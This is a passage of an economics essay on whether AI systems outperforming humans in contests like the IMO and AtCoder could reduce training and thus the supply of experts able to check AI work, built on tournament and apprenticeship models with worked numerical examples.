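# Does AI competition in contests reduce the supply of people able to check AI's work?

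## How AI in contests could shrink the supply of experts

A contest, or tournament, is a competition in which rewards depend on how an entry ranks against the others, not on its quality alone. Examples include the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students work on six hard problems, and data-science competitions on the website Kaggle, where the most accurate predictions win prizes. Illustrators, novelists and musicians compete in a similar way in judged markets, where buyers, judges or audiences choose among finished works and most entries earn little or nothing. People have long used both contests and judged markets to develop their skills, and winning has shown others how skilled they are.

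AI systems now compete too, and in several contests they beat every human contestant. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, where the best human scored 498.27. In the same year, two Chinese companies announced the first perfect AI scores on IMO problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI also won both divisions of that year's AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest among the world's best programmers.

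The worry is that people who cannot win will stop training, and that too few people will later be able to judge what AI produces. This argument is a chain of four links, and any of them could fail:

1. AI lowers the reward that a person can expect from skill in contests (the reward link).
2. People respond by training less, or by never entering (the response link).
3. Contests contribute enough to the total supply of experts for the loss to show (the supply link).
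4. Checking AI's work takes the expertise that those people would have had (the checking link).

Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, makes a similar argument about jobs. Firms hire beginners to do simple work, and the beginners become experts by doing it. Once AI does the simple work, each firm saves money by hiring fewer beginners and plans to recruit experienced people whom other firms trained. If every firm does this, nobody trains new experts, and the shortage shows up only a decade or two later. Lovett presents the loss across whole professions as a prediction, not an observation. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a similar conclusion using an economic model in which automating work gets cheaper very fast while verifying it still takes human time and experience. They call the collapse of apprenticeship the "Missing Junior Loop".

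Both papers describe a risk to the expertise pipeline, the sequence of practice, selection and paid work through which beginners become experts. The risk matters in both papers because of oversight, which means people checking AI systems' output and actions well enough to catch errors and act on them. Contests mostly belong to an early part of the pipeline, before learners are paid.

### What a contest does for a beginner

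Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist, won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in July 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) recounts that he first sat the Canadian Mathematical Olympiad in seventh grade, aged 12, and got most of its five problems wrong. Afterwards he found a blackboard at the University of Toronto and worked for hours on a geometry question he had missed until he solved it. He then practised olympiad problems for five hours a day after school instead of doing his homework. At 15 he won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later he won another with a perfect score. He entered university at 16 and began a doctorate at Princeton two years later. His adviser, Peter Sarnak, kept giving him research problems so hard that he usually came back months later with nothing.

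Contests gave Tsimerman practice on well-made problems a little beyond his reach. They also gave him feedback, since a bad score at 12 showed him what he could not yet do. Medals help universities and mentors pick out teenagers years before there is any research to judge. For Tsimerman, the reward was largely winning itself. He told the magazine that in mathematics, "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win."

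AI threatens some of these functions more than others. Students can still practise on old problems, and feedback may even improve. Bradford (2026), a high-school student in New York, notes in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* that many students turn to AI when they are stuck on an old problem with no readily available solution. Reward and selection are more at risk because both depend on a ranking that people care about and trust.

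One medallist is weak evidence of how much contests matter. Tsimerman had a physicist grandfather who set him puzzles from about the age of three, and a mother who taught mathematics. Mathematicians also disagree about whether olympiads prepare anyone for research, since research problems, unlike contest problems, may not have an answer. Tsimerman thinks they do, because they taught him to keep working on one problem for hours while stuck.

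### Effort and skill investment

Effort is the work a person puts into one contest entry. Skill investment is the time and money a person spends becoming able to compete, before any particular contest. Tsimerman's hours in the exam hall were effort, and his five hours a day after school were skill investment.

Effort in contests and the supply of experts can change independently. A chess player who has to face a machine may try less hard in that game and be just as strong the next morning. But if a fourteen-year-old decides that olympiads are no longer worth the trouble, the world could lose a future expert, and no contest would show a drop in her effort because she never entered one.

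Most studies measure only effort, which shows in a score within a single event, whereas investment in skill takes years and leaves few records. The people studied are also mostly incumbents, who were already active in the field when the strong rival arrived and have done much of their training. People still deciding whether to enter do not appear in the results. In 2026, for example, twelve finalists spent seven hours on AtCoder's algorithm problems while OpenAI's system worked on the same ones. Their scores contain no information about the teenagers who might one day have replaced them.

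### Entrant, tool and substitute

AI can affect contestants by entering the contest against them, by serving as a tool they use, or by substituting for the winner's work in the market outside the contest. In the third case, the contest stays the same but the winner's career prospects shrink.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the route matters. Suppose a student is deciding whether to train for a year for a programming contest. Training raises her chance of finishing first among the people from p₀ to p₁. The winner receives a prize V and, because employers notice, better work later on, worth W. If a year of training costs her c in money and lost time, it pays when

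(p₁ − p₀) × (V + W) > c

Let training raise her chance from 2% to 12%, and let it cost $2,500. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Chance that training adds | Prize (V) | Later value of winning (W) | Expected gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 points | $10,000 | $30,000 | $4,000 |
| AI enters and takes the prize | 10 points | $0 | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Contestants use AI as a tool | 2 points | $10,000 | $30,000 | $800 |
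| AI does the winner's work in the market | 10 points | $10,000 | $5,000 | $1,500 |

She still trains when an AI takes the prize, because employers still pay for the best human programmer. She gives up training when every contestant has the tool, and also when AI does the work outside the contest, even if no AI competes in it. These results depend on the numbers chosen. Someone who competes only for the prize money would have no reason to train if an AI took it. A tool that helped skilled people more than unskilled ones would widen the gap between p₁ and p₀, making training more worthwhile than before.

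How much an AI entrant takes away from human entrants depends on the organiser. At AtCoder, OpenAI's system played in an exhibition match, and the organisers offered 600,000 yen to any participant who finished first and beat it (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). An organiser who ranks people separately can leave V and W more or less intact. Judged markets usually have no organiser who can do this. When a buyer picks a generated image over a drawn one, the AI is both an entrant and a substitute.

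Bradford's impression is that AI has not meaningfully affected contests or how students prepare for them, and that most fellow students are not especially worried about the future of human mathematics. This is evidence against the reward and response links, at least for proctored contests. But it is one student's view of people who still compete, so it would leave out anyone AI had discouraged from taking part.

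Contestants' use of AI tools has already damaged at least one unsupervised contest. Canada used a take-home test, the Repêchage, as one way onto its IMO team. Such a test can't identify the strongest students if nearly anyone can submit perfect answers. Bradford reports that the score needed to advance reached 100% for the first time in the test's history, and that the test was then discontinued over concern about cheating.

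Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, give a mathematical account of how this happens. In their model a contestant's average performance is

μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ)

Here a is creative effort, which yields more for a person with more expertise θ. Mechanistic effort, b, is rule-following work such as trying out settings by brute force. Its yield grows with AI capability γ and does not depend on expertise. As γ rises, contestants shift from creative to mechanistic effort. Once AI is strong enough, everyone relies on mechanistic effort alone, experts and novices perform alike, and the ranking no longer shows who is skilled. The term p₁ − p₀ in the student's sum has then fallen to zero.

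Qiu and colleagues checked the model against nearly 1,500 Kaggle scripts. Stronger contestants used clearly more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about as many mechanistic ones. Those contests predate ChatGPT, so the data fit the prediction for weak AI but don't test the predicted collapse. The model also treats each contestant's skill, θ, as fixed. Contestants choose how much effort to make but not whether to train, so the model supports the reward link but doesn't address skill investment. Qiu and colleagues propose tasks with a large creative component as a remedy, which assumes that AI cannot do the creative part. That looks doubtful for programming contests, since OpenAI's system solved two AtCoder problems that none of the twelve human finalists solved.

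AI tools can also increase the number of contest entries while entrants' skill declines. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) links a surge of proposals in research-funding contests to AI, which may make proposals almost effortless to produce. A rise in entries is therefore poor evidence that people are still training. In judged markets, *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (2024) predicts that the first creators to switch to AI will be those who find making things by hand hardest. Beginners are probably over-represented among them, and they would have learned from doing the work by hand.

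Tsimerman's recent choices illustrate the substitute route. He told Quanta Magazine that he expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he has stopped taking graduate students because a conventional project might prepare them for a career that will not exist. In this case, the mentor withdraws before the learner can respond to incentives. Tsimerman has also written that if problem-solving disappears, many of the people who enjoy mathematics for the problem-solving "might not want to do it anymore", which would be a loss of reward separate from any loss of prizes.

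Evidence on W is mixed. Lovett cites payroll data from the American occupations most exposed to AI, where employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms between October 2022 and September 2025, while employment of those aged 35 to 49 grew by more than 8%. Lovett also cites a Danish study that found no effect on earnings or hours in the first two years of generative AI. It is unclear whether teenagers hear about such figures when deciding how to spend their afternoons.

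### From contestants to checkers

If fewer people train for contests, the effect on the supply of experts depends on how many experts come through contests and how many of those would have become experts anyway. Two of the four Fields medallists of 2026 had competed at the IMO, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026). That share is high, but olympiads attract gifted teenagers, so former contestants would be common among medallists even if olympiads taught them nothing. Lovett, drawing on research into workplace learning, argues that professional expertise forms mainly on the job. If so, losing contests would hurt programming less than losing junior jobs would. Contests probably matter more in pure mathematics, because teenagers can't get jobs doing easy proofs.

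A shortage of experts becomes a shortage of checkers only if much of oversight requires deep knowledge of the subject. Lovett separates surface validation, which means spotting incoherent or implausible output, from substantive validation, which means finding the mistake in work that looks right. People can learn surface validation by using AI, but substantive validation takes that deep knowledge. Some former contestants do substantive validation. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) relied on olympiad medallists to examine AI's performance at competitive programming. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported that Tsimerman is moving to OpenAI to work on AI safety. But medallists are a tiny group, and people who couldn't win a contest may still be able to check a solution. Lovett's argument also assumes that AI will keep needing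 human oversight. If AI became fully reliable on its own, the problem would be displaced workers rather than missing checkers.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Tournament models predict how a rational person would respond as the odds of winning change. Most take skill as given, so only those with a training stage before the contest cover investment in skill. Field studies of dominant human competitors, such as a golfer who wins far more often than anyone else, measure whether rivals perform worse when that person competes, which provides evidence about the effort of people who already compete. Laboratory experiments can replace a human opponent with a machine and hold everything else constant, but sessions are too short for participants to gain or lose a skill.

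Machines passed the best chess players in the 1990s and the best Go players in the 2010s, so enough time has passed to see whether newcomers kept taking up the games. Researchers can use that history to test the reward and response links together over the long run. They can test the same two links in design contests and image markets, where AI competes with people for the same buyers, by tracking who enters, who leaves and what they earn.

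Reports from the 2025 and 2026 contests show whether AI is taking prizes or forcing organisers to change the rules, and surveys show what people intend to do. Contestant numbers can hide a fall in the number of young programmers. Euronews' *From code to reasoning* (2026) reported 386 contestants from 97 countries at the 2026 IOI, but a country normally sends at most four, so the total would hardly change if half of the world's young programmers gave up.

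None of this evidence tests the supply link or the checking link. To test the supply link, researchers would need career records that show how many of the people who now check AI's work once competed in contests, and what similar people who never competed went on to do. To test the checking link, they would need experiments in which people with different skill levels look for errors in the same AI output.

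## What tournament models say about effort against a stronger rival

Most economic models of contests take ability as given and work out how much effort is worthwhile for each competitor. Many predict a discouragement effect, in which a weaker competitor makes less effort because a stronger rival makes winning unlikely. How much effort changes, and sometimes whether it falls or rises, depends on the model's assumptions about luck, costs and prizes.

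### Effort plus luck

Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president, when the person's skills can't have tripled overnight. Their answer was that the president's salary is a prize, and that it gives everyone in more junior positions a reason to work. In the simplest version of their model two workers compete, and each produces

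q = μ + ε

where μ is what the worker puts in and ε is luck. The worker with the higher output gets the prize W₁ and the other gets W₂. Lazear and Rosen had in mind skill acquired before the contest, but later economists usually read μ as effort made during it, and the mathematics is the same.

Each worker adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

(W₁ − W₂) × g(gap) = C′(μ)

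The right-hand side is the cost of a little more effort. On the left, the difference between the prizes is multiplied by g(gap), the likelihood of a result so close that a little more output would reverse it. Evenly matched workers often finish close together, so extra effort often decides who wins. When one worker is far ahead, close finishes are rare, and extra effort is mostly wasted for both of them. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, note that two unequal players in this kind of model always have an equilibrium in which they make the same effort. (An equilibrium is a set of choices that no player would gain by changing alone.)

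Effort can fall quickly as the gap between two players widens. Suppose the difference in luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the prize is worth 1, and effort e costs e²/2. If the stronger player starts one standard deviation ahead, both make 61% of the effort they would make in an even match. At two standard deviations they make 14%, and at three about 1%.

A stronger rival discourages people more when its lead is large relative to the amount of luck in the contest. Luck plays a larger part when a jury picks a short story than when a computer marks a program against hidden tests, so an AI with the same lead in ability would discourage people more in the programming contest.

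In Lazear and Rosen's model, when the weaker player gets a head start, the chance of a close finish depends on the remaining gap, so a full handicap restores the incentives of an even match. A separate ranking for people works much like a handicap, but the organiser has to know which entrants belong in it. Lazear and Rosen showed that when nobody can tell strong workers from weak ones, the weak also want to join the strong league, because its larger prizes outweigh their lower chance of winning. An entry fee doesn't help, because a fee high enough to keep out the weak also keeps out the strong. They concluded that leagues need credentials or some other check on who enters. Canada's take-home olympiad test had no such check on who was using AI.

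### A share of the total effort

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the other standard model in 1980 to study lobbying. It works like a raffle in which people earn tickets through effort, and a more able person earns more tickets for the same effort. Each person's chance of winning is their share of all the tickets.

Take a prize of 100 and a rival who is t times as able. The weaker player makes effort x, the rival makes effort y, and each unit of effort costs 1. The weaker player's expected gain is

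100x/(x + ty) − x

and the rival's is

100ty/(x + ty) − y

The weaker player does best when 100ty/(x + ty)² = 1, and the rival does best when 100tx/(x + ty)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if x = y, which makes each player's effort 100t/(1 + t)². The weaker player then wins with probability 1/(1 + t), and her expected gain, after subtracting her effort, is 100/(1 + t)².

| Rival's ability (t) | Effort on each side | Weaker side's chance | Weaker side's expected gain | Stronger side's expected gain |
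|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 16 | 20% | 4 | 64 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 1 | 81 |

The weaker player puts in less effort because each unit of it now adds less to her chance of winning, and the stronger player also cuts back because she can win without trying so hard.

As her rival gets stronger, the weaker contestant's expected gain falls much faster than her effort. Against a rival nine times as able, she still makes 36% of her original effort but expects only 4% of her original gain. That gain has to cover everything the model leaves out, such as travel, an entry fee or years of practice beforehand. A fee of 2 would be enough to stop her from entering.

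A shortcut makes the rest of this section easier to follow. If a contestant's chance of winning is p, raising her effort by 1% raises that chance by p(1 − p) percentage points. Setting the value of this increase equal to its cost gives

effort = 100 × p(1 − p)

expected gain = 100 × p²

Effort peaks when p, the chance of winning, is one half. A stronger rival therefore lowers the effort of anyone who had an even chance or worse, but can raise the effort of a favourite who had been trying less hard because they were likely to win.

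March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, tested the two-player formula on 192 students in Munich, who spent points on lottery tickets. In some sessions both players got one ticket per point, and in others one player got two. The formula predicts that both players in an unequal pair will spend 11% less than players in an equal pair. With a prize of 1,000 points, players in equal pairs spent 260 points, the stronger players in unequal pairs spent 259, and the weaker ones spent 191, which is 27% less than equals. With a prize of 200 points, the weaker players spent 10% less than equals, a difference that was statistically significant only after controlling for the students' characteristics.

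March and Sahm suggest that favourites don't ease off because they expect to win and would hate to lose. If that is right, the favourite's part of the discouragement effect is missing, and the weaker side's part is larger than the formula predicts. It is unclear how long the weaker side's discouragement lasts. In the contests for the larger prize, weaker players' spending rose from 155 points in the first three rounds to 230 in the last three. But the more cautious students played the weaker role first and then swapped, so the rise may be due as much to the change of players as to learning.

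### A rival whose output is fixed and nearly free

Human champions pay for their effort and ease off when they are safely ahead. Once an AI system exists, another entry costs its owner very little, so the owner has little reason to hold it back. The following illustration, with invented numbers, treats the AI's output as a fixed amount A. A person who makes effort e wins with probability e/(e + A), and her expected gain is

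100e/(e + A) − e

She does best where 100A/(e + A)² = 1, which gives

e = √(100A) − A

The last column of the table adds a second person of equal ability to the same contest.

| AI's output (A) | Effort of one person facing the AI | Her chance of winning | Her expected gain | Effort of each of two equal people facing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 | 25.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 21.7 |
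| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 | 11.4 |
| 81 | 9 | 10% | 1 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A person competing alone against a weak AI needs little effort. As the AI's strength, A, increases, she works harder until A = 25, then less and less until she gives up at A = 100. At that point, her first unit of effort would raise her chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 1, exactly what the effort costs.

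A human rival can't push her that far. The rival's effort multiplied by her ability is 100t²/(1 + t)², which approaches 100 as t grows but never reaches it, because a stronger rival tries less. The rows for A = 64 and A = 81 match those for rivals four and nine times as able in the earlier table. An AI whose owner doesn't hold it back can exceed 100.

The part of the curve where competition from an AI raises effort depends on the person having had no serious competition before. When two equal people are in the contest, neither starts with a better than even chance, and their effort declines from the start. Most contests have many more than two serious entrants, so few people are likely to be such clear favourites that an AI would make them work harder.

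The complete withdrawal at A = 100 depends on the illustration's assumption that every hour of effort costs the same. If effort e instead cost e²/50, the first hour would cost almost nothing and each later hour would cost more than the one before. A person would then still make an effort of about 18 at A = 100 and about 2.5 at A = 1,000. Constant costs are probably more realistic for someone who must take unpaid leave to compete, and rising costs for someone who competes on a free evening.

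### More entrants and more prizes

*Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants* (Stein, 2002) solves Tullock's contest for any number of unequal competitors. *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) uses that solution to explain why a dominant athlete might lower rivals' performance. Field studies have found this effect in some sports but not in others.

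When ten equally able contestants compete for a prize of 100, each makes an effort of 9. If one of them becomes four times as able, the other nine each reduce their effort to 2.6, a fall of about 71%. With only two contestants, the same change in one lowers the other's effort by 36%. The nine still compete, however able the strongest contestant is, because she has no equal rival to make her try hard enough to drive them out.

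Two stars in the same contest push each other to work harder. If both are at least twice as able as everyone else, Babington and colleagues' payoffs imply that the others do best to make no effort. More generally, k equally able stars drive out everyone else once each is k/(k − 1) times as able as the others. With ten stars, a lead of about 11% is enough. A contest open to many AI entries could therefore lose its human contestants even if the AI systems were only slightly better than people.

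Adding entrants can also change how hard people work when all players are equally able. Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, used the Lazear-Rosen model to study this case. When luck is bell-shaped, each player tries less as more players join. When luck is spread evenly over a range, the number of players makes no difference, and with some other kinds of luck, a larger field makes each player work harder. Total effort usually grows with the field, but it can shrink when luck has a heavy tail, meaning that a few entries do enormously better than the rest. Ryvkin and Drugov mention book sales on Amazon as one place where researchers have found heavy tails. So in a judged market such as publishing, many additional AI-written entries might reduce people's effort even if those entries were no better than theirs.

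Szymanski and Valletti (2004), in *Incentive effects of second prizes*, showed that when one of three contestants is very strong, a second prize can be the best way to get effort from all three. As the strongest contestant becomes certain to win, the other two behave as if they were competing only with each other for second place. Suppose a purse of 100 is split into 60 for first place and 40 for second. In the limit, each weaker contestant makes an effort of 10, a quarter of the second prize. If the whole purse went to the winner, they would make almost no effort.

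Adding prizes works against a single star because the star can take only one of them. Many AI entries can take every prize, so adding a third or a tenth just rewards more of them. If a contest has an organiser, they can cap the number of AI entries or let the AI compete outside the ranking, as at AtCoder.

Contests that punish only the worst performance lose less effort when a stronger rival enters. Giebe and Gürtler analysed Lazear-Rosen tournaments with three or more players of unequal strength. When the winner takes everything, stronger players make more effort than weaker ones. When everyone except the last-placed player gets the same prize, weaker players work harder because they are more likely to finish last. These results compare players within one contest, not the same player with and without a strong rival. But adding an AI that is certain not to finish last would change nothing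 for the people in such a contest, since exactly one of them would still miss the prize. A qualifying round that eliminates only a few entrants should therefore keep more of its human effort than a final with one prize.

### Does the discouragement effect hold in other models?

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) argue in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical basis, at least in static contests, where everyone chooses effort once and at the same time. They sort the standard two-player models into two classes. In the first, effort depends only on the difference between the players, and a wider gap lowers total effort in some models and raises it in others. In the second, raising both players' ability also changes how hard they work, and the effect of inequality depends on how it arises.

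In a version of Tullock's contest where abler players produce more effort at the same cost, a gap in ability can lower or raise total effort. When two equal players compete for a prize of 100 and each produces one unit of effort per unit of cost, their total effort is 50. If one player instead produces 1.5 units per unit of cost and the other produces half a unit, the total falls to 37.5. But if one produces four units and the other still produces one, the total rises to 80.

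The arrival of AI resembles that last case, since one competitor improves and the people stay as they were. Total effort rises, but the weaker player's effort falls from 25 to 16 while the stronger player's rises from 25 to 64. Total effort is the right measure for a firm that wants as much work as possible from its staff, but the AI's share of it does not add to the supply of human experts.

Drugov and Ryvkin open their paper with an example that has the same feature. Two players compete for a prize of 1, effort e costs e²/2, and luck is spread evenly over a range of width 1. If τ measures the stronger player's advantage, her effort is τ and the weaker player's is 1/τ. Total effort, τ + 1/τ, grows with τ, but only because the stronger player's effort rises by more than the weaker player's falls.

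With these numbers, however, the weaker player would do better to drop out. Her expected gain at the supposed equilibrium is

1/2 − τ² + 1/(2τ²)

which is zero when the players are equal and negative for any τ above 1. Doubling the range of luck repairs the example. With τ = 1.2 the efforts become 0.6 and 0.417, for a total of 1.017 against 1 between equals, and the weaker player now has good reason to stay. So total effort rises by less than 2% while hers falls by 17%. Even the repaired version works only while τ is below about 1.49. With a larger advantage the weaker player again does better to stay out, and an AI that beats every human finalist may well be past that point.

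The objection has some force for the weaker player too. Drugov and Ryvkin list seven contest models, and their formulas show how one player's effort changes when an equal rival becomes stronger. In five of the models, effort falls if close finishes are more likely between equals. In another, a stronger rival reduces a player's chance of winning without effort, so the weaker player has more to lose by slacking and works harder. In the remaining model, the rival gets a head start and works less, which leaves the weaker player's effort unchanged. This holds only for small head starts. With a prize of 100, a rival whose head start exceeds 25 stops working altogether, and the weaker player faces a fixed output, as in the AI illustration.

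Drugov and Ryvkin acknowledge that a model with discouragement may be the one that fits reality, and that psychology may discourage people even where the standard models do not predict it. They also don't cover contests with several stages, in which a player who falls behind may give up. Their paper gives good reason not to assume that unequal contests produce less work overall, but much less reason to expect someone facing a far stronger opponent to keep working hard.

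### Creators competing with an AI that learns from them

*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* adapts Tullock's contest to online platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Human creators compete for an audience, and each chooses how much to produce, with quality and quantity combined in one number. If all of them together produce s, the AI produces

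α × s^b

where α measures how efficiently the AI uses human work and b, between 0 and 1, how fast it improves with more of it. A creator's share of the audience is her share of everything that people and the AI produce. The audience also grows as people produce more.

When the AI is a separate competitor, the model has exactly one equilibrium in which people keep producing, provided that AI output grows at least as fast as the audience when human work increases. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on people's total output when the audience and the number of creators are large, and presents these as a sign of symbiosis between people and AI. But the lower bound falls as AI gets better at using human work (a higher α). In the paper's simulations, human output and the creators' combined gains both fall as the AI improves.

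Much of this stability comes from the assumption that AI output depends on current human work. With the simulations' default values, halving human output would cut the AI's output by about a third, and if people stopped altogether, the AI would produce nothing. A trained AI system doesn't lose its ability when illustrators stop posting, so the fixed output A may be the better description over a few years. The dependence could still matter over longer periods if AI systems need new human work to keep up with changing tastes.

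In the simulations, production costs start near zero and rise with output, so everyone finds it worth producing at least a little, however strong the AI is. The AI also makes no strategic choices, so the model leaves out the possibility that its owner floods a topic to drive people out. The model describes creators who post often and put little into each piece. According to the paper, it may fit the arts and humanities less well, because people there produce less often and put more thought into each work.

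Coexistence becomes less secure when creators can use the AI themselves at no cost. If they compete over several topics, there may be no equilibrium. In the paper's example, one creator switches to AI and her human rival responds by producing less. The AI then has less to learn from, so the first creator goes back to working by hand. The rival then switches to AI, and the cycle begins again.

With a single topic, an equilibrium exists under a mild condition on how AI output and the audience grow. In it, only the creators with the highest costs use AI. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, the share using AI approaches 100%, and only the few most efficient continue without it. In simulations with 100 creators, a stronger AI lowered total human output but raised the average output of those who still worked without AI, since they had fewer human competitors. The paper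 describes the likely result as a small, flourishing group of professional creators.

The efficient creators are reassuring only if new ones can replace them. The model fixes each creator's costs, so practice never makes anyone more efficient, and the efficient creators never retire. It therefore can't show where their successors would come from once beginners had switched to AI.

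## Models of the decision to train

The models so far take contestants' skill as fixed. A model that includes training adds an earlier stage, in which a person decides whether to pay for training, knowing roughly what she would later earn by competing.

In the two-player contest for a prize of 100, a contestant can expect to gain 25 against an equal, after subtracting her effort, and 4 against a rival four times as able. If nobody can compete without training, and training costs 10, she will train to face an equal even if the skill has no other use, because she comes out 15 ahead. Training to face the stronger rival would leave her 6 behind, so she will do it only if the skill is worth more than 6 to her elsewhere, in wages, enjoyment or standing.

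Training costs 10, so a programmer never needs more than 10 from outside the contest to justify it, however strong her rival becomes. If the skill will bring her 12 in salary, she trains whatever happens in the contest. The stronger rival changes the decision only for people who value the skill at less than 6 outside the contest, and the loss of trained people depends on how many of them there are.

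In a contest between people, each dropout makes winning easier for those who stay. If one of two equals quits, the other can win the prize with almost no effort. An AI system, however, remains in the contest when people drop out. If its output is fixed at 64, as in one row of the earlier illustration, two equal people competing against it gain about 1.7 each. If one of them leaves, the other's gain rises to 4, still less than the cost of training.

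The argument therefore turns on what skill earns outside the contest, and AI may lower that as well.

### Low pay now for a chance at a prize later

Many economics graduates now spend a year or more as research assistants before they apply for a doctorate. These pre-doctoral posts often pay much less than finance or technology firms would. In return, the assistant hopes for a strong recommendation letter from a well-known professor. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models this market and how AI might change it. An assistant's payoff is

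w − c + β × P × V

where w is the wage, c the cost of her effort, P her chance of admission to a top doctoral programme, V the value of the career that follows, and β a discount for having to wait. If βV is 100 and her chance is 30%, she will accept a wage up to 30 below the cost of her effort.

In Wang's model, AI can replace assistants in routine work such as cleaning data, make able assistants more productive, or help weaker assistants catch up. The effect on hiring depends partly on what the professor wants. Professors who want many papers use AI mainly to automate, and any assistants they hire supervise the automated work. Professors who want a few outstanding papers hire at most one assistant and value her for her ideas. Assistant jobs are fewer and pay less when AI is mainly a substitute, but able assistants are worth more when it is mainly a complement, especially to professors who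 want a few outstanding papers.

AI that helps weaker assistants can also make it harder for professors to identify the able ones. Suppose that hard work improves an assistant's chance of admission by an amount worth 20 to her, and that the effort is a burden of 10 for an able assistant and 30 for a less able one. Only the able one works hard, so a professor can identify her by her good results. If AI cuts those burdens to 8 and 15, both work hard, and a professor who judges by results can no longer tell them apart. Wang expects professors to respond by judging assistants on original ideas instead of polished code, which may favour students from elite universities that teach such skills.

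AI can also make every assistant more productive without creating any more doctoral places. Professors then write more good recommendation letters, and each one helps less with admission. Wang concludes that wages must stay level or fall for assistants to keep taking the job, but the payoff formula implies the opposite. If the chance of admission drops from 30% to 20%, an assistant needs 10 more in wages, unless AI makes her work at least that much easier. If professors don't pay more, the first to leave will probably be those who can't afford to work for low pay in the hope of admission. Wang notes that low pay already keeps out talented students without family money.

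Wang makes predictions, such as a decline in praise for coding skill in recommendation letters, but presents no data to test them. The model also treats each assistant's ability as fixed, so it helps to explain who enters this stage of training but not how much anyone learns there.

### Which skills a contest still rewards

In the model by Qiu and colleagues, performance is the sum of creative work, which depends on expertise, and mechanistic work, which depends on AI. Contestants compete for prizes and also receive a "baseline gain", such as a better reputation, that grows with their performance regardless of their rank.

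An example with invented numbers shows what this implies for training. A contestant has four hours to divide between creative and mechanistic work. Spending a hours on creative work adds θ × ln(1 + a) to her performance, where θ is her expertise, and spending b hours on mechanistic work adds γ × ln(1 + b), where γ is the capability of AI. The table gives her performance with the best split.

| Expertise (θ) | Weak AI (γ = 1) | Strong AI (γ = 10) |
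|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 16.1 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 16.7 |

With weak AI, training up to an expertise of 2 more than doubles her performance. With strong AI, the same training adds nothing, because she performs best by spending all four hours on mechanistic work. An expertise of 4 still improves her performance with strong AI, but only by about 4%, and that gain disappears at γ = 20.

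The pattern in the strong-AI column also appears in the general model, where Qiu and colleagues show that at moderate levels of AI capability, less able contestants all perform alike while more able ones still stand out. A beginner would then have to train for years before her skill affected her results. Because the baseline gain depends on the same performance, it stops rewarding expertise at the same point as the prizes do, so in this model a skill that no longer wins contests isn't worth 6 elsewhere either.

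Qiu and colleagues compare each contestant with someone who does the same task for the baseline gain alone. They find that competing makes less able contestants, but not the most able, do too much mechanistic work. If people learn more from creative work, which seems likely, contests would give the least practice to the less able contestants, who need it most.

Qiu and colleagues recommend giving a larger share of the prize money to the top performers, which increases creative effort in their model. But all the contestants in that model are people. If an AI entrant is sure to take first place, a bigger first prize gives the other contestants no more incentive to compete, and Szymanski and Valletti's case for a second prize looks stronger.

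The level of AI capability at which everyone performs alike rises with the expertise of the best people, so AI tutoring that made them better would postpone the collapse. Qiu and colleagues cite studies in which AI helped novices learn faster, and another in which students' exam scores fell after they adopted AI. They leave to future research whether tutoring would raise that level faster than AI improves.

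### Apprentices who pay with their work

Outside contests, many beginners exchange labour for training. A junior lawyer, for example, reviews contracts for less than the work is worth to the firm, and the partners teach her in return. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens to this exchange when AI can do the simple work. As Rayo told Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing." The junior can't replace her labour with money, because she has none to pay up front and can't credibly promise to pay later.

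AI can also make fully trained people more productive, so a junior has more to learn and the firm has more to gain from her. The effect on training depends on what *Training in the Age of AI* calls the expertise leverage ratio: the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below e, this is not guaranteed. The senior has less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

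A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose the interest rate is 10%, so that knowledge that permanently raises a person's yearly output by 1 is worth 10. An apprentice works without pay, and in return the master teaches her knowledge equal in value to each year's work. If she produces 50 in a year, the master must teach her knowledge worth 50, which raises her yearly output by 5. Her output therefore grows by 10% a year until the master has nothing left to teach.

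The growth in her output cancels out the interest, so the whole apprenticeship is worth her starting output multiplied by the number of years it lasts:

y₀ × ln(Y/y₀)/r

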